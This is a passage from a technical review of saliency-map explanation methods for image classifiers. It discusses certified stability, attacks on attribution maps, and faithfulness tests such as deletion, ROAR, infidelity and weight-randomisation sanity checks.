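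The gradient and Guided Backpropagation show that a method can have a high certification rate and still produce uninformative maps. At the last layer, their maps were almost constant, with a grid-like pattern unrelated to the photograph. Anani and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. For the gradient on a ResNet, a simpler explanation is that the network averages each feature map over the whole grid before it computes the class scores, so a small change has the same effect in any cell. The gradient is therefore identical everywhere, whatever the image shows, which makes the map perfectly stable but uninformative.

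Deleting pixels according to these two empty maps still caused a steep fall in the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the deletion pattern itself disrupted the network. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out this weakness in such tests, so the deletion results at the last layer deserve little weight for any method.

Analysts normally see gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP maps computed at the input and Grad-CAM maps computed at the last layer, so only one half of the table applies to each method. At the input, Integrated Gradients does badly. Its maps changed least in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, but the procedure could certify almost none of their pixels. Grad-CAM does fairly well at the last layer, partly because its maps contain so little detail. On ResNet-18, the 49 values in a 7 by 7 grid determine the labels of all 50,176 pixels. RISE is also coarse,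 with random masks that Anani and colleagues enlarged from a 6 by 6 grid. LRP is the exception, combining a high certification rate with the most detailed maps.

The LRP guarantee applies only to one set of propagation rules, including a rule for the convolutional layers that passes on only positive contributions. It does not cover ordinary LRP heatmaps. Dombrowski and colleagues had earlier made LRP maps copy those of other photographs. Their finding does not contradict the guarantee, because they attacked ordinary LRP maps and set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

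Some results depend on the network. RISE did about as well on ViT-B/16 as on the convolutional networks, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did worse at the last layer. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP or CAM on ViT-B/16. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark without certificates, also found Grad-CAM++ less stable on ViT-B/16, with an instability score of 17.18 compared with 0.19 on a convolutional network. The most stable method it reports for ViT-B/16 is Attention Rollout, which traces how a transformer's layers pass attention from patch to patch. Its score of 0.09 is less encouraging than it sounds because its maps were nearly flat.

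The two leading methods, RISE and LRP, need very different amounts of computation to certify. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks for each RISE map, so certifying a single image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network. LRP needs about 100 forward and backward passes. Certifying RISE maps is therefore feasible for a few difficult hospital scans but impractical for a satellite archive.

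### How small the guarantee is

A radius of 0.10 is hard to picture, and comparing it with the attack in the previous section helps. Repetto and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change each of them by up to 2/255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If all of them change by the full amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is

(2/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.00784 × 388 ≈ 3.0

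Anani and colleagues do not state their scale. If they also used a scale from 0 to 1, the attack is 30 times the size of their certified radius. Many ImageNet networks receive values that have been divided by about 0.23, and if the noise was added after that step, the ratio would be about 130. Either way, the attack is far larger than the guarantee covers.

On the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker who stays within the radius can change about 665 of the 150,528 values (0.4%) by one brightness step each. Even harmless processing, such as rounding a sensor's readings to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, typically moves the image by about 0.44, more than four times the radius.

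Different settings would not close the gap. At τ = 0.75, a radius of 3.0 would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, on a scale where black to white spans 1. With the noise kept at 0.15, even a label that recurred in all 100 copies would support a radius of only about 0.22, and no practical number of copies would be enough for 3.0. Anani and colleagues reached radii of 0.17 and 0.22 by adding more noise, but most methods then had fewer certified pixels. At the last layer, localisation also fell below chance for most feature-map methods, with CAM and Grad-CAM the exceptions.

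A certified map gives an analyst very little protection against a deliberate attack, because the guarantee covers only very small changes. The certification rate is more useful for comparing explanation methods, since it does not depend on how well someone designed an attack. It directly measures how consistently a method labels pixels under random noise, and the guarantee against deliberate changes is derived mathematically from that consistency.

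### Guarantees for a whole map

The certificate by Levine and colleagues came six years earlier and gives one number per image, a minimum for the overlap between the top K pixels before and after an attack. It also starts from noisy copies. If hᵢ is pixel i's average score over the copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, then pixel i is certain to stay above pixel j whenever

Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ hⱼ

where ρ is the largest ℓ2 change the attacker may make. The 2 is there because the attacker may lower one pixel and raise the other at the same time. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with an average of 0.70 stays above every pixel with an average of 0.59 or less.

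A guarantee about pairs of pixels also guarantees a minimum overlap between the top K pixels before and after an attack. Suppose that K is 100 and that the 80th pixel is certain to stay above the 120th. If fewer than 80 of the original top 100 remained, at least 21 other pixels would have entered the top 100. At least one of these must have started below 120th place, and it would have to overtake a pixel from the original top 80, which the inequality rules out. At least 80 of the original top 100 pixels therefore stay in the top 100.

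Levine and colleagues first tried this on a version of SmoothGrad and got a useless guarantee. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the uncertainty in the averages alone required a gap of 0.79 between two pixels on a scale of 0 to 1. Increasing the number of copies to 8,192 cut the uncertainty in each average from 0.395 to 0.031, but the result was still poor. The method worked when they gave the highest-scoring pixels in each copy a 1 and the rest a 0 before averaging. They called this Sparsified SmoothGrad, and Anani and colleagues later used the same kind of labelling for individual pixels. A few extreme values seem to have caused the poor results, because capping the brightest 1% worked almost as well.

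Levine and colleagues plot their ImageNet guarantees for ρ = 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is about a hundredth of the ℓ2 size of the largest change Repetto's attacker can make. In their attacks on small CIFAR-10 photographs, Sparsified SmoothGrad resisted much better than SmoothGrad. But Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, resisted as well as Sparsified SmoothGrad, although its best certified overlap on ImageNet was only 0.02%. A method with almost no guarantee can be hard to attack in practice, so an analyst should not reject one just because its certificate is weak.

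Anani and colleagues list several later guarantees for whole maps, including a tighter version of Levine's bound. They object that an analyst can't tell from a single number which part of the map is safe. For example, a radiologist might learn that 80% of the top pixels will stay among the top pixels after a small change, without knowing that the nodule lies in the other 20%.

### Bounds for methods that cover parts of the image

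Guarantees can also be derived without smoothing, directly from the stability of the classifier. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived bounds this way for methods such as occlusion, RISE and LIME. They assume that the classifier's score has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the image by a distance r changes the score by at most L · r.

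An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, each of which can change by at most L · r, so the score can change by at most 2L · r. A RISE score is an average of outputs, so it can change by at most L · r. Adding up over d patches or pixels gives

occlusion: ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ 2L√d · ‖x − x′‖

RISE: ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L√d · ‖x − x′‖

These bounds help explain why RISE certified so well. Its scores change only slightly when the model's outputs do, whereas a gradient can change sharply even if the output stays the same.

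A small change in the scores can still reverse a heatmap. The occlusion map of the two-pixel model moved a distance of only 0.014 when it reversed. L is 1 in that model, so the bound is 0.04, and the map stayed well within it even though all the importance moved to the other pixel.

L is also difficult to compute for a realistic network, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as often overly conservative. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, tends to lower L. In their experiments with wine-quality data and handwritten digits, it made maps based on Shapley values (a game-theory method for dividing credit) more stable.

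Their other result concerns changes to the model instead of the image. If two models' outputs never differ by more than a certain amount, their occlusion maps differ by at most 2√d times that amount. An evaluator could use this to argue that compressing a model slightly will not change its maps much. The result offers less protection against a dishonest supplier, because the bound holds only if the outputs also agree on partly covered images, and a supplier could build a model that behaves normally on complete images but differently on covered ones.

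### Guarantees published since

Recent research also explores other kinds of guarantee. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat the explanation as a set of image regions. They show the classifier only those regions, then reveal a few more and check whether the classification stays the same. In one example, LIME picked out regions that a vision transformer correctly classified as a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more regions changed the answer to "coral reef".

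Earlier work on this problem asked for a guarantee that no small addition would change the classification. Jin and colleagues criticise it because the guarantee applies to a heavily smoothed classifier, which is less accurate than the original, and because the guaranteed number of additions is usually too low. They estimate how often the classification survives instead:

stability rate = share of all sets of up to r extra regions that leave the classification unchanged

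Random sampling can estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, using 738 samples, whatever the size of the model or the image. This takes far less computation than certifying a RISE map, and it works on the original classifier.

Unlike the certificates above, the stability rate applies to a fixed image and measures whether the highlighted regions are enough to support the classification. An attacker who alters the image could produce a new map that highlights different regions, and that map might have a high stability rate too. The rate is also an average over random additions, so at a rate of 95%, one addition in 20 still changes the classification.

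Other researchers try to make the maps themselves more stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies ways to reduce the curvature of the function a network learns. In Dombrowski's analysis, reducing this curvature limits how much a gradient map can change. The paper also finds that, for vision transformers with standard attention, the stability of attention-based maps depends on how widely the network spreads its attention across patches.

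## Whether a stable map describes the model

Some of the gradient maps that Anani and colleagues certified almost completely were nearly blank. Even a completely stable map can therefore be unfaithful. Subhash, Chen and colleagues warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that people who use an unfaithful explanation can draw wrong inferences and so make bad decisions.

Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness because the evaluator can compare the two maps, whereas there is no known correct map to check faithfulness against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a model would not need a saliency map. Faithfulness tests therefore change the image, the training data or the model's weights, and check whether the output or the map responds as it should.

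### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test blacks out pixels from highest-scoring to lowest and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is good, confidence should fall early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. The insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Confidence should rise early, so a larger area is better.

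In this invented example, a satellite image has four parts of equal size: a truck's cab, its cargo bed, its wheels and the road. The classifier's confidence in "truck" is 0.90 if the cab is visible, or if the bed and the wheels are both visible. Otherwise it is 0.10. Map A ranks the parts in the order cab, road, bed, wheels. Map B ranks them in the order bed, cab, wheels, road.

| Parts deleted or inserted | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
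|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.60** | **0.40** | **0.80** | **0.60** |

Each area is the mean of the average confidences at the four steps. For map A under deletion, the area is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.60.

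Map B scores better on deletion and map A scores better on insertion, although both tests worked correctly. The cab alone is enough for the classification, and map A ranks it first. But deleting the cab doesn't undo the classification, because the bed and wheels remain. Deleting the first two parts in map B's ranking does undo it, while following map A's ranking uses a step on the road, which doesn't help.

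Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected. They show that any of three common measures can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two. One measure checks whether the highlighted features are enough to support the output, another checks whether the output depends on them, and the third is infidelity, described below. They argue that this happens because a set of highlighted features has no definite meaning until someone decides how to read it. They recommend choosing the test that fits the explanation's purpose instead of looking for a single correct one.

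Insertion is the closer match for a radiologist who asks whether the highlighted patch alone would support the diagnosis, and deletion suits one who asks whether the diagnosis would stay the same without it.

### Blacked-out pixels and other unfamiliar images

In the truck example, blacking out a part simply removes it. A real network may also react to the black patch itself, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. For example, it may mistake the patch for an additional object, as *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) describes.

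Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike its training data.

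Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on five convolutional networks and three image collections, one of them a large set of chest X-rays. They added two dummy maps that contain no information about the network: random noise and the output of an edge detector. Any sensible test should place these last. Their paper opens with a single photograph for which Guided Integrated Gradients came first of four methods on deletion and Blur Integrated Gradients came first on insertion. Both are variants of Integrated Gradients. The first adapts the path from baseline to image to suit the model, and the second starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. That pair of winners applies only to the one photograph. The averages over all 15 combinations of network and collection also disagree, but with different winners:

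| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into black | Insertion into blur | One-step perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | **0.266** | 0.521 | 0.758 | 0.454 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.273 | **0.708** | **0.794** | 0.495 |
| Gradient | 0.293 | 0.371 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.505 | 0.697 | 0.452 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.295 | 0.532 | 0.712 | 0.488 |
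| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.561 | 0.707 | **0.562** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.772 | 0.496 |
| Random noise | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.401 | 0.564 | 0.315 |

ReciproCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients. Higher is better in the last three columns.

Random noise beats Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on deletion, probably because a random map scatters black dots over the whole image, which disrupts the network quickly, whereas Grad-CAM blacks out one compact region and leaves the rest looking normal. The gaps between methods on deletion are also tiny compared with the spread in each method's results, which ranges from about 0.15 to 0.35. An evaluator who used deletion alone to choose between these methods would be relying largely on chance and artefacts. Insertion into a blurred image is more credible,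 since the random map came last in 12 of the 15 combinations, compared with only two on deletion.

The last column shows results from the test that Nieradzik and colleagues propose as a replacement. It moves every pixel up or down by one brightness step, in the direction that should hurt the classification most, and then undoes the changes in the order given by the map. Confidence recovers sooner with a better map. The altered images are still normal inputs for the network, and the two dummy maps ranked lowest in all 15 combinations. SmoothGrad ranked first and the plain gradient second on all three collections, including the X-rays.

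However, the design favours those two methods. For a change as small as one step, the confidence lost at each pixel is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient there. Restoring pixels in order of gradient size, which is how a gradient map ranks them, therefore recovers confidence fastest. The test shows which map best predicts the effect of many tiny changes, but an analyst usually wants to know what would happen if a nodule or a shadow were missing.

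### Infidelity

The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues makes the choice of change explicit. It treats the map as a prediction of how far the score will fall when the image changes, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of [I · h(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I))]², over changes I

Here x is the image, I is what the evaluator subtracts from it, h(x) is the saliency map and S is the class score. The product I · h(x) is the predicted fall in the class score, and S(x) − S(x − I) is the actual fall. A perfect result is zero, which means the two are equal.

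The two-pixel model's score is the value of its brighter pixel. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map is (1, 0) and the occlusion map is (0.01, 0). The occlusion map is in units of score per unit of brightness, as Yeh's formula requires.

| Pixels set to 0 | Actual fall | Fall predicted by the gradient map | Fall predicted by the occlusion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
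| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Which method has the lower infidelity depends on how the evaluator covers the pixels. If the evaluator covers one pixel at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has 0.49. If the evaluator covers both pixels at once, the gradient has 0 and occlusion has 0.98.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gradient is the best possible map for tiny changes to single pixels, and occlusion is the best for single pixels set to zero. Any method whose scores add up to the total change in the model's output is perfect for a jump from the whole image to a baseline, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. A low infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the changes used to compute it. For photographs, they suggest removing whole squares, because neighbouring pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel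 contained.

The measure has two practical weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the map, as the ℓ2 distance does, and large changes to the image, such as covering squares of it, again produce inputs unlike the network's training images.

### Retraining after removing the top pixels

Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to get rid of this last problem. It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
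2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with an average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set.

The new network was trained on damaged images, so the damage no longer falls outside its training data. If its accuracy drops sharply, the missing pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

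Hooker and colleagues first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, and removed features in that order. Accuracy soon fell if they didn't retrain the model, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

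They then tested 18 variants of common methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each setting. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random choice, and its averaging made the gradient and Integrated Gradients perform worse than they did with a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two methods closely related to SmoothGrad, did far better than random on all three collections. SmoothGrad-Squared is what Levine and colleagues called Quadratic SmoothGrad, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

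Positive and negative gradients cancel when averaged, which probably explains part of this. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in half of the noisy copies and −2 in the other half, the class score depends on that pixel, but SmoothGrad gives it 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 4. Squaring a single map without averaging brought the methods slightly above random, which fits this explanation but does not account for the much larger gains from averaging squares.

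The result also depends on which calculation a piece of software uses for "SmoothGrad". Hooker and colleagues averaged signed gradients. The formula given earlier averages absolute values and would give the same pixel a score of 2, so their result does not directly apply to it. Hooker and colleagues also note that the original published code for SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default. The good results that Repetto and colleagues reported for SmoothGrad under attack may therefore come from a different calculation than the bad results here.

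A more basic objection to ROAR is that it scores new networks, while the analyst wants to understand an existing one. For the classifier that recognises aircraft by their shadows, an accurate map marks the shadows. ROAR removes them from every image, and the new network learns to recognise wings instead. Accuracy hardly drops, so the accurate map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than of whether it explains a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant evidence can make a good map score badly, but they argue that a sharp fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the original model used the missing pixels. This supports the methods that did well, but a bad score is still only weak evidence against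 a method.

### Why blurry maps do well

Another weakness concerns the shape of the removed area. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported ROAR results on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose latest version appeared at a 2026 workshop, studied the effect systematically. Their clearest evidence comes from two maps that contain nothing about any model. One removes randomly scattered pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of retrained networks on bird photographs:

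| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The rectangle would rate as a much better explanation under ROAR, because a network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels but cannot recover a bird's missing head.

Slightly blurring real saliency maps improved their average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blurring used no information about the image or the model, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it could not have added information about the model to the maps. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

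The theorem does not prove that the blurred maps are worse. Averaging neighbouring values can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information, and it may do the same for a speckled map. The rectangle is stronger evidence, because it cannot be an accurate explanation. It also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the two methods' lead may come from the shape of the area they remove.

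Deletion without retraining tends to have the opposite bias, favoring speckled maps, because scattered black dots disrupt a network that wasn't trained on such images. If a method with speckled maps does better on deletion and one with blob-like maps does better on ROAR, the results may reflect the tests' biases more than differences in the methods' quality.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAR's successor, Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD fills each missing pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the gap is less conspicuous. This is meant to address another problem with ROAR, that a retrained network can read the class from the outline of the gap. With the gaps filled this way, retraining also barely changes the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84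 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves a lot of computing and means that it tests the analyst's own model.

Blurry maps still had an advantage when Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD. Blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons. The researchers advise publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its score, so readers can see how much of a method's lead might come from blur.

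### Scrambling the model

The tests so far change the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead, because a map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. They first replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

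Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. For both methods, the map of a bird looked the same even after every weight was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis according to which Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This makes its crisp outlines look convincing, but an edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues could still redirect Guided Backpropagation maps by altering the image, so an attacker can change these maps with invisible edits even though randomizing the network does not.

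With Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, the signs of the pixel scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the scrambling started, but the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradients are. An analyst whose heatmap displays only absolute values could easily mistake a map of a random network for a map of the trained one.

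Whether a method passes also depends on how the evaluator compares the maps. When compared by structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may only be due to the measure's bias towards dark maps, but it makes Grad-CAM's pass less certain than it appears in the summary.

Failing the weight-scrambling test is stronger evidence than passing it. A method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass without explaining anything, because scrambling the weights would completely change its map.

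A method's failure may depend on the images used to test it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that if a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps will look alike. The paper therefore builds images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the object that decided the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

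This partly restores the case for Guided Backpropagation. The method can show which of two objects a network relies on, but with a single object its maps may show little beyond the outline. Classifying aircraft in overhead imagery falls somewhere between these cases, because the image contains both an aircraft and a shadow.

Another criticism, the subject of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), concerns the order of scrambling. When an evaluator starts at the output, the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. They still respond to the same edges and textures, so a map that draws on those responses can legitimately keep its shape.

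### Agreement with an expert's outline

In medicine, evaluators often have an outline of the disease drawn by a radiologist. The outline marks where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the model used, so the method whose maps match it best does not necessarily describe the model best.

Nieradzik and colleagues argue strongly against this, much as Bauer and colleagues did against grading methods on localisation. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs by spotting the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. Choosing a saliency method because its maps match the radiologist's outline would then hide the evidence that the classifier is useless for untreated patients.

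An outline can be misleading even if the network uses the right part of the image. It treats every enclosed pixel as equally important, but the network may need only part of an object to classify it. A map that marks only the edge of a tumour could be correct yet cover little of the outlined area. Nieradzik and colleagues concede that neither saliency maps nor their own test can handle a decision based on the absence of something, such as a finding of "no disease", because there is no region to highlight. Many screening X-rays are normal, so this limitation affects routine work.

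A saliency map's agreement with an outline is better evidence of faithfulness when the evaluator controls which part of the image determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses two-object images in which only one object determines the label, so a network that classifies new images accurately must be using that object. Agreement with a radiologist's outline on an ordinary X-ray is weaker evidence because the network may be using another clue that predicts the same diagnosis.

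## The trade-off between stability and faithfulness

The most stable explanation method possible would draw the same map for every image and reveal nothing about the model.

The model also limits how stable a faithful map can be. For example, a classifier that switches between the two halves of an aircraft's shadow can use different pixels in two images that look identical to an analyst. A method that draws the same map for both images misdescribes the model's behavior on at least one of them.

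However, a map that changes sharply between similar images can also be unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues prove that if a map is much more sensitive to small image changes than the model is, it must predict changes in the class score badly, and so have high infidelity, for some nearby image. In the two-pixel model, for example, the score is the value of the brighter pixel. When the first pixel is blacked out, the gradient map at (1.00, 0.99) predicts that the score will fall by 1.00, while the map at (0.99, 1.00) predicts no fall. The actual falls are 0.01 and 0. Because the predictions differ by 1.00 and the actual falls by only 0.01, at least one prediction must be far off.

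Both maps are still exactly right for tiny changes, so whether the jump between them is an error depends on how large a change the map is supposed to predict.

### Smoothing the two-pixel model

Smoothing makes the jump smaller. If softplus, the rounded version of ReLU, replaces the ReLU in the two-pixel model, the gradient map gives the first pixel a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

and gives the second pixel the remainder, so that the two scores add up to 1. A lower β means heavier smoothing.

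The last column below shows how well each smoothed map describes the unsmoothed model. It is the average infidelity at (1.00, 0.99) and (1, 0) when an evaluator blacks out the first pixel, the second pixel or both.

| β | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Map at (1, 0) | Average infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.16 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.10 |
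| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.08 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.16 |

At β = 10, the maps of the two similar images are almost the same, and the map at (1, 0) still gives all the importance to the first pixel. This setting is both more stable and more faithful than almost no smoothing.

At β = 0.1, the map at (1, 0) is about (0.52, 0.48), which is what β = 10 gives for two nearly equal pixels. But the original model's score at (1, 0) depends only on the first pixel, and the second would have to rise by 1.00 before it affected the score. The map is now very stable because it is almost the same whether the two pixels are equal or one is much larger.

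### How much smoothing is too much

Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They computed SmoothGrad maps for handwritten digits (MNIST) and increased the noise from at most 0.1 per pixel to at most 2.0. Sensitivity, their measure of instability, kept falling as the noise grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

They also derived a bound that helps explain the turning point:

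infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the maps being averaged

C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors in the individual maps tend to cancel. C₁ measures how much the model's behaviour varies between the noisy copies, relative to the size of the errors in their maps. With a little noise, the model treats the copies similarly, so C₁ is small and averaging mainly removes errors. With a lot of noise, the model handles the copies differently, and their maps are no longer about the image the analyst is looking at. The bound becomes useless once C₁ reaches 1/4, where the denominator is zero, although the paper states a looser condition.

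Yeh and colleagues give a simple example in which averaging helps. Their function of two numbers, a and b, alternates between following only a and following only b as the gap between them changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, its value is 16, and raising b to 15.9 increases the value to 18. The gradient at the starting point is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. A heavily averaged gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts that increasing b by 4 will add 2 to the value.

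The main experiments used noise of 0.2 and averaged 200 copies. Each table cell gives the result without smoothing and then with it, and lower is better throughout.

| Images | Method | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input × Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input × Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
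| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Input × Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing did not change the sensitivity of Input × Gradient on CIFAR-10 or the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet, so Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that it improved both measures for every method on every dataset. On ImageNet, whose photographs are the closest of the three datasets to an analyst's images, smoothing roughly halved sensitivity but barely changed infidelity. These results support moderate smoothing as an easy way to gain stability, but offer little evidence that it makes maps of large photographs more faithful.

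A trade-off does appear on ImageNet when different methods are compared. Yeh and colleagues designed a map to minimize infidelity when square patches are missing. On ImageNet, it had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest sensitivity (1.33) of any method they tested. On MNIST, the same method was best on both measures. These figures are averages over only 50 images per dataset.

They also tested whether people could learn anything from the maps. One half of each image showed a bird or a frog, and the other half showed a caption. One classifier relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from the maps which half the classifier was using. Participants were right 47% of the time with plain gradient maps, 50% with smoothed ones, and 88% with the map designed for low infidelity. Smoothing had improved the faithfulness score, reducing infidelity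 from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants using smoothed maps still did no better than guessing. Each percentage is based on about 32 answers, so the difference between plain and smoothed maps is too small to mean anything, but the much higher result for the low-infidelity map is convincing.

### Smoothing the activations instead of the image

Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative to SmoothGrad called β-smoothing, which produces a map in one forward and backward pass instead of the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically takes. The original network still classifies the image, but the explanation method works on a copy in which softplus replaces every ReLU. They found that setting the softplus parameter β to around 1 worked well.

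They prove that the two approaches are equivalent for a network with one ReLU. The gradient of a ReLU is a step, 0 on one side of the corner and 1 on the other. Averaging it over noisy inputs gives the fraction of those inputs that land on the upper side, which rises gradually as the original input crosses the corner. For a particular bell-shaped noise distribution, this curve is exactly the gradient of softplus. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.8/β, so more noise corresponds to a lower β.

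The two-pixel model has one ReLU, so we can check the result there. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.15 per pixel gave (0.68, 0.32) at (1.00, 0.90). The matching β is about 8.6, which gives (0.70, 0.30). The values differ slightly because SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise, while the proof uses a distribution with a slightly different shape. Dombrowski and colleagues have no proof for deeper networks, but they observed that the two kinds of map look similar.

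Their first experiment used images that an attacker had altered to change the unsmoothed map. Lowering β or adding more noise in SmoothGrad restored the original map. This defence works only if the attacker doesn't expect it.

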